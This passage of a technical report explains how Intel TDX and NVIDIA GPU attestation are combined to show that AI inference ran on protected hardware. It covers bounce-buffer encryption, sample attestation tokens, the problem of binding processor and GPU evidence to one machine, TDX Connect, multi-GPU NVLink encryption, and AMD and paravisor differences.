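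A prompt reaches the GPU through a "bounce buffer", memory that the host, the VM and the GPU can all read. Software in the VM encrypts the prompt and places it in the buffer. A copy engine fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory. The GPU can then compute on unencrypted data at full speed. The answer goes back the same way, encrypted with a different key.

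The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if anyone changes the message. It also uses a 96-bit number that increases with every message, so two identical prompts look different once encrypted. Each side keeps its own count, so if the host resends an old message, decryption fails because the receiver's count is already higher. No number may repeat under the same key, so the software has to change the key before it uses up the 2⁹⁶ − 1 available values. The keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

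The GPU also needs a barrier against the host, which can normally read its memory and control registers directly. In confidential-computing mode, a firewall blocks the protected memory and hides most registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of the H100's register space, four bytes at a time. With the mode off, about 8 per cent of the reads returned non-zero values. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, and only 1,042 of roughly 4.2 million locations still returned other values. The researchers asked NVIDIA what those locations do and why they need to stay readable.

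### Why the GPU needs a confidential VM

The session protects data only between the processor and the GPU. The prompt starts in the VM's memory, which also holds the driver's copies of the session keys. If the host could read that memory, as it can in an ordinary VM, the encryption would not protect the data from the host, even though the GPU's attestation reports would still be valid.

NVIDIA therefore requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, AMD's equivalent. Even then, an intruder who gets into the confidential VM also controls the GPU, because the driver in the VM configures it.

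The VM also controls when the GPU may start work. In full confidential-computing mode, the driver blocks jobs until someone sets a "ready" switch, normally after the GPU has passed attestation. Users can also set the switch by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). A GPU running jobs in this mode has therefore not necessarily passed attestation, so an outside verifier needs to see the attestation result.

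### Reading a sample result

A verifier can do these checks with its own software or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NVIDIA launched NRAS for the H100 in July 2023 and added support for Blackwell in January 2025, four months before Morrison's talk. The table shows the main fields for the first GPU in Intel's sample.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
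| hwmodel | GB100 | The GPU's hardware model |
| ueid | 8372…1204 (48 digits) | A number that identifies this individual GPU |
| eat_nonce | dfd20f0d… | The nonce for this check |
| secboot | true | Secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | disabled | Debugging is off |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | 590.48.01 | The driver version |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The VBIOS version |
| measres | success | The measurements match NVIDIA's reference values |
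| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | true | Every GPU in the request passed |

The last field covers the whole request, and the others come from the entry for one GPU. The second GPU in the sample has the same nonce, driver and model but a different ueid, as it should if the server contains two GPUs. The result also includes a SHA-256 hash of each GPU's entry, so a checker can detect if an entry has changed since NRAS issued the result.

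A hwmodel value of GB100 supports the claim that the GPU was a Blackwell, since Intel identifies GB100 as Blackwell. GB100 is the name of a chip design, so it doesn't show which Blackwell product the server contained. NVIDIA defines the field only as "GPU Hardware Model" and doesn't explain how NRAS fills it in. Anyone who has only the NRAS result is therefore relying on NRAS to have read the evidence correctly. Keeping the original certificate chain provides stronger evidence, because it includes a certificate for the GPU's model.

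The VBIOS version offers a useful cross-check. In the 2025 release notes, versions for the main Hopper products start with 96, those for the B200 with 97, and those for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, with 98. The sample's version starts with 97, which fits a B200. A value of "true" in the field x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check doesn't show which generation the GPU belongs to. NVIDIA defines the field as true for both Hopper and the older Ampere generation, but it is also true in the Blackwell sample, so the definition is probably out of date.

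An overall "true" can also hide differences in what the mode protects, because a Hopper GPU and a Blackwell GPU can both pass.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential VM | One, or all eight in certain servers | Up to eight |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted through bounce buffers | The same, with a design for direct encrypted access |
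| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

The NVLink row matters most for large models, which spread their work over several GPUs. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, the GPUs exchange partial results unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware to encrypt this traffic at close to full speed.

Blackwell's protections arrived in stages. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes eight-GPU protection for Blackwell, but the release notes from the same month allow only one GPU per confidential VM. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590 and full NVLink encryption. A mid-2025 record that identifies a GPU as Blackwell therefore doesn't show that all of these protections were running. The driver version helps to determine which ones were.

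Direct encrypted access would let the GPU read and write the VM's private memory over a hardware-encrypted link, without a bounce buffer. The processor must support this too, and Intel calls its version TDX Connect. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still used bounce buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained initial support for direct encrypted access in February 2026.

The generations also differ in how they protect memory. The H100's main memory is in the same package as the GPU and holds unencrypted data while the GPU works. NVIDIA considers the package a sufficient defence against common physical attack tools. The RTX PRO 6000 uses memory chips outside the GPU package, so it encrypts the data it sends to them.

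Vera Rubin, the next generation, is already on sale. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, November 2026) reports that it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. NVIDIA states that confidential computing on the Vera Rubin NVL72 covers the full rack, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes it as the first platform to do this. The rack uses NVIDIA's own CPUs, so it wouldn't fit a claim about Intel and NVIDIA chips. Attesting so many parts as one system also brings new difficulties, which NVIDIA's Nertney and Gilson (2026) discussed at a conference in June.

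### What outsiders could inspect

NVIDIA publishes the source code of some of its drivers and attestation tools. Gu and colleagues modified the drivers to record each message to the GPU, and intercepted the tools to extract reports and certificates. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, is partly closed-source, but the team could see which keys it requested by replacing an encryption library it uses with their own version. They then compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents and white paper.

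Gu and colleagues could see messages entering and leaving the GPU, but not the closed firmware that handled them. They also couldn't observe how the GPU system processor hands over to SEC2, or how the closed part of CUDA protects the data and programs it sends. It is also uncertain which engine produces the attestation report. A 2023 NVIDIA talk said it was the foundation security processor, while the patents say it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since both engines are inside the trusted boundary.

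Their server had AMD processors, and they tested one H100 at a time. The findings about the GPU's own keys and certificates should also apply to an Intel server with an H100. These findings are weaker evidence about Blackwell, which the team did not test. Their study of the driver code suggests that NVIDIA has moved some of the start-up work from one engine to another in Blackwell. The researchers told NVIDIA about the security problems they found.

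### NVIDIA's case and what remains on trust

NVIDIA argues that security has to begin in the silicon, below any software that an attacker might control. As a chip maker, it can build the necessary changes into the GPUs it sells. Graviton, a 2018 academic design for protected GPUs, required changes to the GPU's command processor, so it could be tested only in emulation. Customers can run existing programs on NVIDIA's protected GPUs without rewriting them, and NVIDIA reports only a small loss of speed. Attestation usually takes place once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

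A single attestation report from Monday is weak evidence of a server's state on Friday. NVIDIA recommends attesting regularly, and a record of a long computation should show when each check took place.

However often the checks run, the verifier still has to trust that NVIDIA protected the identity keys during manufacture and that it revokes certificates promptly when a key leaks. The verifier also has to trust that NVIDIA's firmware is sound, because a GPU running flawed firmware will still match the published values. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its connections.

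Someone who runs the verification software locally doesn't have to trust NRAS's verdict but still has to trust NVIDIA, because Intel's local verifier gets its reference values and revocation answers from NVIDIA. This is reasonable for a claim like EQTY Lab's, because NVIDIA is not the company making the claim. It would be much less reassuring to a government that suspected NVIDIA, because outsiders cannot inspect the closed firmware to check that NVIDIA's reference values describe something safe.

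## How are the two proofs joined, and what shows that they concern the same machine?

An Intel quote has no field for a GPU, and an NVIDIA report has no field for the confidential VM that uses the GPU. Intel and NVIDIA therefore offer composite attestation, which checks both chips in one request and returns one signed result. This saves the relying party work but doesn't by itself show that the two chips are in the same machine.

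### One request, two verifiers

Intel Trust Authority is Intel's online verification service. It checks quotes from trust domains in public clouds, private data centres and smaller sites. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, set out the combined procedure for the H100 in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*. It runs as follows:

1. An application asks Intel's client, a program in the trust domain, for a combined result.
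2. The client fetches a signed nonce from Trust Authority.
3. The client gives the nonce to NVIDIA's driver, which sends it to the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce. The client also obtains a quote for the trust domain.
4. The client sends both pieces of evidence to Trust Authority, with any policy that the application's owner has set.
5. Trust Authority checks the quote and forwards the GPU's report to NRAS, NVIDIA's verification service.
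6. NRAS checks the report and returns a signed result.
7. Trust Authority checks NVIDIA's signature, places NVIDIA's result inside its own, and signs the whole.
8. The relying party checks Intel's signature and reads the result.

The result is a JSON Web Token, a short text containing named fields and a signature. In June 2026, Intel published a sample token that combines the passing GPU results described earlier with a section for the trust domain. The trust domain had debugging off. Trust Authority issued the token even though the domain's processor had the status OutOfDate, with six security advisories against it.

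Receiving a token therefore doesn't mean that the machine passed. The relying party has to read the fields or write a policy that checks them. Intel's policies are short programs, and one of its examples accepts a server only if every GPU has the hardware model GB100 and driver 590.48.01. That policy would accept the sample with the out-of-date processor, because it checks only the GPUs.

The sample also has fields that would help an auditor, including the identity of the physical machine and which Intel security table the verifier used (number 21). RTMR3, the register that usually covers applications, contains only zeros, so the quote probably doesn't show which AI program was running. The token expires five minutes after Trust Authority issues it.

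### Whom the relying party trusts

Anyone who checks the raw evidence has to trust Intel and NVIDIA as chip makers, and accepting the combined token instead means also trusting their two attestation services. NVIDIA's service, NRAS, has to compare the GPU's measurements correctly, and Intel's, Trust Authority, has to check the quote, check NVIDIA's signature and copy NVIDIA's findings accurately. The GPU section of Intel's sample token contains those findings but no signature from NVIDIA, so someone who has only the token must trust Intel to have reported them correctly.

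The arrangement keeps the cloud company from verifying its own servers, but Intel still builds the processor, certifies its key and verifies its quote.

Yeluri and colleagues also describe a route where the client contacts NRAS directly and gets a separate token from each company. They recommend the combined token because it takes a single call. Separate tokens preserve NVIDIA's own signature, which is useful in a record that auditors may open years later, but someone then has to show that the two tokens belong together.

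Trust Authority also depends on NRAS. If NRAS is down or times out, Intel issues no token, even when nothing is wrong with the processor, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel advises customers to retry failed requests and to get an NRAS access key, since NVIDIA doesn't guarantee service without one. A gap in a series of tokens may therefore have an innocent cause, but it still leaves that period without evidence.

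Intel's optional local GPU verifier reduces this dependence by letting Trust Authority compare the GPU's measurements locally instead of sending the report to NRAS for a verdict. The relying party trusts Intel's component, rather than NRAS, to do the comparison, but still depends on NVIDIA's reference values and revocation responses.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* describes a design in which the model arrives encrypted and a service called a key broker holds the decryption key. The broker releases the key only after the verifier has approved the processor, the GPU, the guest software and the nonce, so an operator who fails the check cannot use the model. The broker also logs each decision with a request number and the policy version.

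### Two valid reports from two machines

Suppose an operator owns two servers. Server A has a genuine Xeon running a trust domain, and a GPU with confidential-computing mode off. Server B has a genuine B200 with the mode on. A hospital asks for attestation of server A and sends the nonce N. The operator gets a quote from server A, forwards N to server B, and returns server B's GPU report with server A's quote. The verifier receives

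Sign(Xeon A; N, measurements of the trust domain)

Sign(GPU B; N, measurements of the GPU)

Both signatures are valid, and the matching nonce shows that both chips signed after the hospital sent N. It doesn't show that the chips are connected, because a nonce isn't secret and a GPU will sign any nonce it receives. If the hospital then sends its scans, software on server A could pass them to the unprotected GPU, where the operator can read them.

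The GPU's report doesn't identify the VM that the GPU serves, so the report can't be used to detect the swap. Intel's documentation allows evidence from two servers, saying that the GPU may be local or remote as long as its driver runs on the same server as the GPU. Researchers showed in 2025 that a verifier could accept a GPU report from another machine.

EQTY Lab's claim depends on solving the binding problem, which means showing that the Intel and NVIDIA chips worked on the same job. Without a further link between them, a valid Intel result and a valid NVIDIA result would show only that the company had access to both kinds of chip.

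### Guest code that checks its own GPU

One way to link the two proofs is to have a program in the trust domain check the GPU. The host chooses which GPU to assign to the trust domain, so the program initially treats that GPU as untrusted. The program gets the GPU's report from the driver and verifies it. It must also confirm that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of the driver's encrypted session. The program sets the GPU's "ready" switch and lets jobs run only after both checks pass.

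A remote verifier can't watch this happen, but the quote contains measurements of the guest's software, so the verifier can tell that this particular program was running. If the program always stops when the GPU fails the check, a working server means the GPU passed.

In EnclaveX, which Schambach and colleagues built, the VM measures its kernel as it starts, including a module written for attestation. The module has the driver attest the GPU, and the system sends the reports from the VM and the GPU to a separate attestation service, which runs in a protected environment that users can check. If both reports satisfy the user's policy, the service issues a signing key. The module then hashes the AI program, signs the hash with that key and sends the signed hash to the service. The service releases the data's decryption keys only if the hash is also on the approved list.

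Customers can do this with chips already on sale, but they have to supply the program or choose a platform that includes it. A combined token from Trust Authority doesn't show that the guest made any such check. The verifier also needs to know the program's expected measurement and have reason to think the program is correct, because a carelessly written version might accept any valid NVIDIA report that reached it over the network, and its measurement would still match its published hash.

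Even if the program is correct, the encrypted session shows only that the trust domain and the GPU share keys, so they could still be in different machines. In principle, a host could forward the encrypted traffic to a GPU in another building. The data would stay protected and the work would become much slower, but a claim about the GPU's location would be false.

### A hash of the GPU's evidence in the quote

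The trust domain can also write the link into the quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes "unified attestation", in which the system first collects a signed report showing that all the attached GPUs are genuine and in confidential-computing mode. It then adds details of the machine and places the combined data in the quote's user-data field, REPORTDATA. A validator elsewhere in the network receives the quote.

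REPORTDATA holds only 64 bytes, far less than a GPU report, so a practical design stores a hash. If N is the nonce, G the GPU's report and K a public key that belongs to the trust domain, the guest can set

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(N ‖ G ‖ K)

SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The verifier receives N, G and K alongside the quote, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in REPORTDATA. If the operator replaces G in transit with a report from server B, the hashes no longer match, and the operator can't change the one in REPORTDATA to fit because Intel's signature covers that field. The hash also shows that the GPU signed G before the trust domain asked for the quote.

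However, the hash doesn't show how the guest got G. If the operator feeds server B's report to a guest program that doesn't check where it came from, the program will hash it and the hash will still verify. The hash therefore has to be combined with measured guest code that obtains the report from its own GPU. Without the hash, someone could swap the report after the guest had checked it, and the record would name the wrong GPU even though the right one had passed.

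A guest could also include in its quote a hash tied to the session key it shares with the GPU. This would link the quote to a live connection, whereas a GPU report alone could come from another machine. The verifier would still need matching evidence from the GPU, such as its signature on the messages that set up the session, to avoid relying only on the guest's account.

The hash works with today's quotes and requires no hardware changes, but it isn't included automatically. In Intel's sample token, the trust domain supplies a nonce and a public key but nothing about the GPU. The decentralised system also requires later attestation requests for a VM to come from the same internet address. This is much weaker evidence than the hash, because an operator can route traffic from several machines through one address.

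### Device assignment in hardware

The PCI Express standard now includes a protocol for connecting a device to a confidential VM, called the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Intel describes TDX Connect, its version of direct encrypted access, as an implementation of the processor's side of TDISP 1.0. The technical notes *Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)* explain how a device joins a trust domain:

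1. The device proves its identity over SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's driver and GPU already use, and supplies its certificates and firmware measurements.
2. The hypervisor and the TDX module set up encryption on the PCIe link. The keys pass through the module, and the hypervisor never sees them.
3. The hypervisor assigns one of the device's interfaces to the trust domain. The trust domain checks the device against its own policy, accepts the memory addresses that the device will use, and starts the interface.

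In the current design, the guest's driver holds the session keys, so evidence about the link is evidence about the guest's software. With TDX Connect, the same Intel module that gathers a trust domain's measurements also helps control which device can join that domain.

The guest still has to apply a sensible policy, because checking device identities does little good if the trust domain accepts every device. The result also has to identify the device that the trust domain accepted, because a remote verifier can't observe the PCIe link. Both makers' hardware and firmware also have to follow the protocol correctly.

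The hardware has arrived well before the software. Intel says that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect and that NVIDIA planned to support the same approach on Blackwell. Intel expected host operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025, but at NVIDIA's 2026 GTC conference it was still showing TDX Connect as a preview. TechTime's *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud* (2026) reported in June that an Intel team in Israel was still building it.

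Linux developers are adding support in stages. *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lists four stages for the shared code that AMD, Intel and others are developing. The first encrypts the link, the second lets a VM lock a device's settings and accept the device, the third adds direct access to private memory, and the fourth attests the device's certificates and measurements. In March 2026, *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed Intel's part of the link encryption and described it as a prerequisite for trusted device assignment. A reviewer was still commenting on that patch series in July (*Re: [PATCH v2 15/31] coco/tdx-host*).

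A customer with Intel and NVIDIA chips can therefore buy processors with the feature but can't yet rely on standard Linux for the whole procedure. That may change, since Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel would concentrate its confidential-computing work on TDX, including trusted device connections. EQTY Lab's demonstration came too early to use the feature, and its launch announcement named Xeons from the generation before Xeon 6, so any link between its Intel and NVIDIA evidence must have come from software.

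### When the processor's evidence is false

*C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential VMs, describes the processor as the "attestation trust anchor" for a GPU in confidential-computing mode. The GPU's link to the VM depends on the processor's evidence, so the link can't be trusted if that evidence is false.

An attacker who has extracted a valid quote-signing key from a genuine Xeon can forge a quote. The usual threat model excludes the physical attacks that might extract the key, but an operator with physical access to the machine may try them anyway. The forged quote contains the published measurements of a guest program that always checks its GPU, although no such program is running. The attacker gets a fresh report from a genuine B200 elsewhere, puts SHA-512(N ‖ G ‖ K) in REPORTDATA, and signs the quote with the extracted key.

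The verifier finds an approved program, a genuine GPU report, the right nonce and a matching hash. Measuring the guest code gives no protection here, because the measurements are invented. The matching hash doesn't help either, because anyone can compute a hash, and this one was evidence only because of Intel's signature. NVIDIA's signature is real, but it covers only the GPU, so it doesn't fix the problem.

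TDX Connect wouldn't protect a remote verifier either if the verifier learned about the device only through the same quote, because the forger could falsely claim in it that a trust domain had accepted the B200. A defence would need evidence that doesn't depend on the stolen key. For example, the GPU could authenticate the processor it is connected to and sign the processor's identity, provided that the attacker hadn't also stolen the key the processor uses to authenticate itself to the GPU. Until such evidence is available, a composite result is about as strong as the Intel attestation.

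### A shared format for the result

Trust Authority is one verifier, and a bank, a hospital and a regulator may each insist on a different one. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for combined results, so that a relying party can read results from different verifiers in the same way. The group comes from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, and the profile covers trust domains with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The July 2026 version is a draft that expires in January 2027.

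A result in this format has three parts:

- The TDX part gives the trust domain's measurements, the machine's platform identifier and the processor's security status.
- The guest part describes the operating system and how it started. On Azure this comes from a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records start-up measurements in many PCs. It shows, for example, whether secure boot was on and whether anyone had enabled kernel debugging.
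- The GPU part contains NVIDIA's findings, with a separate entry for each GPU.

Within each part, the format separates what the machine reported from what the verifier concluded. The verifier can also attach the raw evidence, which would let an auditor of a record like EQTY Lab's repeat the checks without relying on the original verifier. The result also includes a temporary public key from the guest. The relying party encrypts its secret with that key, so an intermediary who copies the message can't decrypt it.

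The GPU part also has a "purpose" field. A GPU can respond to an operator's maintenance system separately from the VM that is using it, so the field lets a relying party reject a result that somebody obtained for maintenance and then presented as evidence about a confidential VM. The value in the draft's sample is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", and TDISP connections have their own value.

Kostal and colleagues say the relying party should release its secret only when the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and that all of them are bound together. Trust Authority's token lets the customer decide whether to keep one GPU and take a failed one out of service. The stricter rule is easier to apply and leaves less room for mistakes, but a single bad GPU makes the whole VM unacceptable.

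Each part has its own status, such as "affirming" for a good result, and the combined status summarises them. The draft notes that the exact definition is still open, but its preference is to use the lowest:

combined status = min(TDX status, guest status, GPU statuses)

This formula compares the quality of the parts but does not check whether they are in the same machine, so a good trust domain on server A and a good GPU on server B would produce the combined status "affirming".

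A separate field records whether all the parts are "provably bound to each other", as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, and its definition doesn't specify a method of proof, so two verifiers might write "true" after quite different checks. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a relying party should treat "unknown" or a missing field as a refusal. A program that reads only the combined status would accept both.

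The sample token shows why the details need reading. Its processor is out of date and has two advisories against it, yet the TDX part and the combined result are both "affirming", presumably because the verifier's policy tolerated the missing patches. The sample is plainly a mock-up, since one field identifies the GPU as Hopper and others as Blackwell, but a real verifier could also return "affirming" for an out-of-date processor.

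The draft also assumes that the hardware doesn't change after set-up. Somebody has to prevent new GPUs from being added while the VM is running, because the result describes the machine only as it was when the verifier collected the evidence. The draft assumes too that GPUs don't share confidential data with one another over links such as NVLink.

### One server, four inputs

In this version of the two-server example, server A has its own B200 in confidential-computing mode. A hospital sends a nonce and will release the key to its scans if verification succeeds. The table shows how each method handles four inputs, assuming that the Intel evidence is genuine. "Separate checks" means that the verifier checks a quote and a GPU report with the same nonce but has nothing that binds them to each other.

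| Input | Separate checks | Measured guest code | Hash in REPORTDATA | TDX Connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Fresh GPU report from server B | Miss it | Catches it if the report reaches the guest | Catches it if someone swaps the report after the guest makes the quote | Catches it if the quote identifies the accepted GPU |
| Yesterday's report from server A's GPU | Catch it | Catches it | Catches it if the verifier also checks the GPU's nonce | Needs a nonce in the remote result |
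| New GPU added after the check | Miss it | Catches it if the code blocks or checks new devices | Misses it until the next quote | Keeps the GPU out until the guest accepts it |

If everything is correct, the hospital gets an "affirming" result in the draft format. If the verifier also has proof of the link, the binding field is "true" and the hospital can release its key. If the verifier made only separate checks, it should report "unknown" in that field. The hospital should then withhold the key, even though nothing is wrong with the server, because it can't tell this case from the next one.

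Every part can still be "affirming" when the report comes from server B. The operator might give that report to the guest, hoping the guest will take it for its own GPU's, but careful guest code will detect that a different GPU is at the other end of the session. Or the operator might replace the report after the guest has produced its quote, which the hash will reveal. A hospital that wants to stop both attacks needs both the session check and the hash.

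A stale GPU report is the easiest to catch, even without binding, because it contains an old nonce. But a fresh quote can contain the hash of a stale GPU report, so the verifier has to check the nonce in the GPU report as well as the one in the quote. In the draft format, the GPU part records whether the nonce matched, and a mismatch should lower the combined status.

An added GPU is the hardest case because all the evidence was true when the chips signed it. In the current design, a new GPU can't read the trust domain's private memory. It receives confidential data only if the guest's driver opens a session with it, so measured code can protect the hospital by refusing new devices or attesting each one before use. With TDX Connect, a new GPU can't access private memory until the trust domain accepts it. Neither protection changes the token the hospital already holds, which still lists only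 the original GPU. Intel's sample token expires after five minutes, but the one in the draft profile lasts eight hours. To learn of a change before the token expires, the hospital has to request fresh evidence.

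## What gets harder with several GPUs, other makers' chips and different clouds?

The earlier examples used one Intel trust domain and one or two GPUs. A large model may need eight GPUs or several servers, and the company running it may rent both Intel and AMD machines from more than one cloud. Each change adds parts to check or alters what a valid signature covers.

### Data between GPUs

The partial results that GPUs exchange over NVLink come from the user's prompt and the model's weights, so anyone who can read this traffic may learn about both. On a standard server with eight Hopper GPUs, the traffic passes through four switch chips called NVSwitches.

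NVIDIA normally places NVLink and its switches outside the trust boundary, so a GPU has to encrypt data before sending it to another GPU. On Hopper, the data has to go through the copy engines to be encrypted, which slows some programs down. NVIDIA therefore offers Protected PCIe mode, which puts NVLink inside the trust boundary and lets GPUs send data over it unencrypted. Traffic between the processor and the GPUs stays encrypted. All eight GPUs have to belong to one confidential VM, so no other customer's VM shares the link.

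In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a customer asked whether a physical attack could expose NVLink data. The reply said it could, but that equipment for recording the traffic may be hard to get because NVLink is proprietary. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's protection should defeat attacks that use devices inserted into the PCIe bus. An attacker with the right equipment would therefore face weaker protection on NVLink than on PCIe in the same Hopper server. This matters most when the machine's owner is also the one making a claim about it.

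Protected PCIe mode also can't renew its encryption keys while the VM is running. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, users have to shut down the VM and launch it again to get new keys. The record of a long job may therefore have to cover several launches, each with its own quote.

Blackwell GPUs, by contrast, encrypt NVLink traffic. Corvex's *Encrypted NVIDIA NVSwitch and NVIDIA NVLink fabric protect data in use* (March 2026) announced a production deployment of this arrangement on B200 servers, with Intel's TDX on the processors and Intel Trust Authority checking both them and the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption stops the switches from sending one GPU's data to several others at once, so programs that use this feature have to send the data another way.

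The draft profile from Kostal and colleagues assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, an assumption meant to stop data from leaking between them. The profile's assumptions suit a VM in which each GPU runs its own smaller model, but not one large model spread over several GPUs. If a hospital's scan goes to a model spread over eight B200s, for example, information derived from the scan reaches all eight. The relying party then also needs evidence that NVLink encryption was on, and the draft's sample result, which covers a single GPU, has no field for it.

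### Switches and the eight-GPU limit

Hopper's switches handle unencrypted data in Protected PCIe mode, so a customer needs to check them too. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a tool doing this inside the confidential VM. The tool counts eight GPUs and four switches, sends the GPUs a nonce and checks their reports. It then creates a second nonce for the switches and checks their reports. It also compares the connections between devices (the topology) with the expected layout, and sets the GPUs to "ready".

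The topology check matters because eight valid GPU reports could come from eight different servers. But a remote verifier again relies on the trust domain's measurements to know that the tool ran. NVIDIA builds the policies into the tool, so customers can't change them. Google Cloud's attestation interface has a data type for exactly this set of eight Hopper GPUs and four switches.

The procedure doesn't carry over to Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Attestation* requires a particular switch chip, the LS10, with support for Protected PCIe mode, and only Hopper has that mode. Blackwell needs the check less because its switches carry encrypted data, which a compromised switch could interrupt but couldn't read without the keys. NVIDIA also says its hardware can measure and sign NVSwitch firmware, using a dedicated security component on the switch. This lets the operator check the firmware, but it doesn't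 by itself add the result to the evidence a customer's VM collects.

Intel accepts at most eight GPUs in one request to Trust Authority, which is enough for one standard server. A model running on two such servers needs two trust domains, two requests and two tokens. Both tokens can be valid without showing that the servers worked on the same job, so the binding problem arises again between servers. The servers can solve it by exchanging quotes, checking them, and setting up an encrypted connection with keys named in those quotes. They also lose the speed of direct transfers between a GPU and the network, which NVIDIA's release notes list as incompatible with confidential computing.

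NVIDIA's newest systems require attesting more hardware at once. The Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection in its rack, according to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026), so a full check would have to cover all 72 GPUs.

### Processors that measure only at launch

AMD's confidential VM technology is called SEV-SNP, and Arm's design is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, matched their measurements to Intel's:

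| What someone wants to check | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | Launch digest | Initial measurement (RIM) |
| Firmware settings | RTMR0 | None | REM0 |
| Kernel and start-up options | RTMR1 | None | REM1 |
| Operating system's programs | RTMR2 | None | REM2 |
| Reserved for other uses | RTMR3 | None | REM3 |

Arm's extensible measurements (REMs) work like Intel's runtime registers, and Linux handles both through one interface. Rezabek and colleagues knew of no CCA hardware on general sale when they wrote, so the Arm column mostly described a specification.

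Clouds also differ in which components they measure into each register. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists the bootloader under RTMR1 and the kernel under RTMR2. A reference value therefore has to come with a description of what the cloud company measured into each register.

The AMD Secure Processor calculates AMD's launch digest, a single hash, before the VM starts. On Google Cloud, the digest covers the virtual firmware, the layout of a few special memory pages, and the starting state of each virtual processor. Each virtual processor adds to the hash, so two VMs with identical software but different numbers of virtual processors have different digests.

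Suppose the operator starts a hospital's VM with an altered kernel that copies every scan to another machine. On an Intel server at Google Cloud, the altered kernel changes RTMR2, so the quote no longer matches the reference values. On an AMD server, the launch digest is still correct because the firmware is genuine. AMD's signature is valid and the nonce matches, but the hardware measurement does not show that the kernel was altered.

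One remedy is to measure more software at launch. *C8s* has the processor measure the firmware, kernel, initial file system and user programs before the operating system starts, but changing any of these files then produces a new digest. The launch digest still can't cover a model that the VM downloads later. For that, a measured program can hash the model and put the hash in the user-data field of a fresh attestation report.

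Another remedy is a virtual TPM, which can keep adding measurements after launch. But Google Cloud says software, not the AMD processor, attests these values, so a customer who relies on them has to trust whoever runs that software.

### Accelerators from other makers

AI companies also use AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Intel's combined check accepts GPU evidence only from NVIDIA devices, the draft profile takes its GPU part from NVIDIA's verifier, and C8s covers only NVIDIA's GPUs. To get the same assurance for another accelerator, a relying party needs the accelerator's maker to provide equivalent keys, signed reports, reference values and revocation. The relying party also needs proof that the accelerator serves the attested VM.

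Without evidence from the accelerator, a quote can still show which driver and serving program the VM loaded, but not whether the accelerator ran genuine firmware or protected its memory from the host.

Much of the value of Intel and NVIDIA attestation comes from separating the chip's maker from its operator. AMD, like NVIDIA, sells GPUs that other companies install and operate, but in a server with AMD processors and AMD GPUs, one company would certify both. Google and Amazon design accelerators and also run the data centres that contain them. Even if attestation for Google's TPUs were technically sound, Google Cloud's customers would have to trust Google as both maker and operator.

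### The cloud provider's own layer

Some clouds put a small layer of their own software, called a paravisor, inside the confidential VM, between the customer's operating system and the hypervisor. It supplies virtual devices and lets the cloud company move a running VM to another machine. It also has more privilege than the customer's operating system, so a malicious paravisor could read the customer's data without breaking the hardware's encryption.

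With a paravisor and a virtual TPM, the chain of trust gains a link:

1. The processor measures the paravisor, and the quote carries that measurement.
2. The paravisor runs the virtual TPM and puts a hash of the TPM's public key in the quote's user-data field.
3. The virtual TPM records the customer's operating system as it starts, and signs the result.

Intel's signature then covers the operating system only indirectly. If the paravisor has a flaw, the quote can be genuine while the virtual TPM's measurements are false. To rule this out, a customer has to know what the paravisor does, which requires its source code and the ability to build a copy with the same hash. Rezabek and colleagues note that this isn't always possible. Microsoft's paravisor for Azure was closed-source until the company introduced OpenHCL, which is open source.

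A virtual TPM can also run in the host's software, outside the confidential VM, but its measurements are then only as trustworthy as the hypervisor. Designs such as COCONUT, another open-source paravisor, avoid this by running the virtual TPM inside the protected boundary.

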